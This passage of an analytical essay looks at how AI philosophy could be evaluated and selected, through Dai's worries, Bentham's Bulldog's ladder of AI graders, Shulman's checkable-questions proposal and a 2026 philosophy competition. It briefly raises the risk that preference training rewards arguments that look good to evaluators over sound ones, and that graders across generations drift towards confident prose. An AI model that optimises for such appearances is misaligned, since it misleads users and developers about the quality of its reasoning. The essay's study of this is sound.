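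Dai has also argued that even a model that had learned to do good philosophy might never show it. A user who can't recognise good philosophy won't know how to prompt for it, for example by naming the right philosophers to imitate. Preference training could then remove the ability by rewarding arguments that look good to users. A developer comparing two versions of a model would have the same trouble. If one identified a real flaw in a popular argument and the other defended that argument elegantly, the evaluators might well prefer the defence.

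Dai cites Newcomb's problem as evidence that experts share the difficulty. A very reliable predictor offers someone an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Many professional philosophers would take both, reasoning that the money is either already there or not. Dai thinks this is a mistake, because people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million.

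The example shows how hard the claim is to test. Philosophers who favour taking both boxes will see a colleague's agreement with them as a sign of good judgement. The two camps can't both be right, so many trained philosophers are wrong about a question they have studied. But an outsider can't tell from the disagreement which philosophers to hire as judges.

Philosophers also disagree about what good philosophy is. A reader of Dai's post points out that admirers of Jacques Derrida and analytic philosophers, who value explicit argument, may each deny that the other side is doing philosophy. Dai replied that he hopes a better understanding of philosophical method will help settle this. If it doesn't come in time, he supposes that AI developers will choose training texts by their own taste. He also worries that if AI models came to sound much better at philosophy without reasoning much better,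 many people would start to trust them with it, which almost nobody did when he wrote.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog takes the more hopeful view that people are generally better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did very good work than to match it.

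This is plausible, but it supports less than it seems to. Many philosophers admire Parfit's arguments and reject his conclusions, so they are recognising his skill. To know whether he was right, they would have to know whether some objection defeats his argument, whether a reply defeats that objection, and so on, much as with the chess move. An expert can therefore confidently reject a muddled essay and still be a poor judge of which of two excellent essays with opposite conclusions is right. A developer who wants a competent assistant for philosophers may need only evaluators who can spot the muddled essay, but one who wants correct answers in ethics needs evaluators who can judge between the excellent ones.

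### Philosophers who grade AIs that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog builds a selection procedure, the "escalating ladder", on the claim that judging is easier than doing:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI models on how well they reason.
2. Developers modify the models to earn higher grades, until the models are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which developers improve in the same way.
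4. Each generation grades its successor, for as long as graders can judge work above their own level.

Small errors could build up over generations of graders. Suppose each generation applies a standard that correlates at 0.95 with the previous generation's, and the errors are independent. The correlation with the original standard would be 0.95^10, or about 0.60, after ten generations and 0.36 after twenty. If each generation correlated at 0.8 with the last, which is still far more consistent than the psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers, the correlation would fall to 0.33 after five. If the errors all leaned the same way, such as towards confident prose, the models would move steadily in that direction.

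The calculation assumes that no generation corrects its predecessor's mistakes. More capable graders might do so, and the standard could then improve over successive generations. But correction and drift may look alike to people less capable than the models. If the tenth generation overturns a judgement that human philosophers were sure of, the philosophers have to decide whether it is right, though by then the models are supposed to be better judges than they are. Developers could try the ladder in mathematics first, hiding the Lean results from the graders, running several generations, and then checking whether the later models prove more theorems or only get better grades.

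The essay says that graders should reward skill, not agreement. If philosophers gave high marks to models that shared their opinions, the ladder would reproduce those opinions. But the essay also says that grading for skill alone might reward a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian equally and never bring them together. Skill and agreement are also hard to separate. The essay says that graders may treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning, and that philosophers plausibly know that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, is false. A grader who is as sure of that as she is that the Earth is round might mark down a strong defence of the theory while believing that she was marking its reasoning.

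Developers could run several ladders with different models and trust the conclusions they converge on. But that agreement would be weak evidence if the models had learned from overlapping texts, or if every ladder started from the same few philosophers.

### Choosing by the questions that have answers

The essay's other proposal, which it credits to Carl Shulman and calls arguably the most promising, is to select AIs by testing them on questions with checkable answers, so nobody has to recognise good philosophy. Developers would first train several highly capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even where they fit those intuitions badly. The developers would then test them all in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would put the uncheckable questions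 to the AI that did best, or combine the answers of several that did well.

This works only if success carries over from one kind of question to the other. In the earlier selection model, using a test to pick the best of ten candidates gains 1.54 × r standard deviations, where r is the test's correlation with the competence at issue. Nobody knows r for philosophy. If it were about 0.70, the test would do as well as the model's single expert. At 0.3 the gain would be 0.46, little more than with the single layperson, and at zero there would be no gain.

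People who think philosophy is much like other sciences, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson does, have some reason to expect a high value. Methods do sometimes carry over. For example, philosophers borrowed the idea of a set of bets that is certain to lose from gambling, and used it to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Dai is more doubtful, because science and mathematics have fairly explicit accounts of ideal reasoning and philosophy has none. In Kirgis's experiment, too, agents that handled the engineering well had poor judgement about research. This shows that one system can be good at checkable work and bad at open-ended work, but not whether the system that is best at the first would also beat its rivals at the second, as Shulman's proposal requires.

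A harder problem is that two AIs could score the same on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics. Suppose both predict elections and chemical reactions equally well, but one starts from the intuition that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive today, and the other doesn't. No forecast or experiment would favour either intuition. The essay acknowledges that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but expresses the hope that highly capable AIs would at least lack common human biases, such as failing to grasp large numbers.

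Developers could test part of the idea now by ranking AIs on mathematics and seeing whether the ranking predicts how well they forecast, then trying other pairs of checkable fields. If rankings in one checkable field didn't predict rankings in another, there would be little reason to expect them to predict competence in ethics. A positive result would be encouraging, but extending it to questions without answers would still be a guess.

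### A competition judged by philosophers

A 2026 competition is a practical test of expert selection in philosophy. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising what they call the first AI Philosophy Competition, with money from Forethought. Entrants may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI must have generated most of the text, and each entrant must submit a report explaining how they produced it. The essay prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods.

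The organisers have named twelve judges, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, with more to come. All twelve work broadly in the analytic tradition, so an essay in Derrida's style would probably do badly even if it were good. The announcement gives no marking scheme. Entries close on 31 October 2026 and results are planned for the end of January 2027, so there are no winners to assess yet.

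The judges will see only the essays that entrants choose to submit. Someone who generates 200 essays has to pick three, and if Dai is right, she may discard the best one. The reports on method could show who made this first selection and how, which might be more useful to developers than the winning essays. A winning essay will show what a model can produce when a skilled person chooses among its attempts, but not how good its philosophy usually is.

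The organisers could also learn something about the judges. If each judge marked the essays alone before discussing them, the marks would show how much leading philosophers agree about quality. Including a few unlabelled essays by people would show whether the judges mark AI philosophy differently when they don't know its source. Since the judges have defended many views in print, the organisers could also check whether each judge gave higher marks to essays that supported that judge's views.
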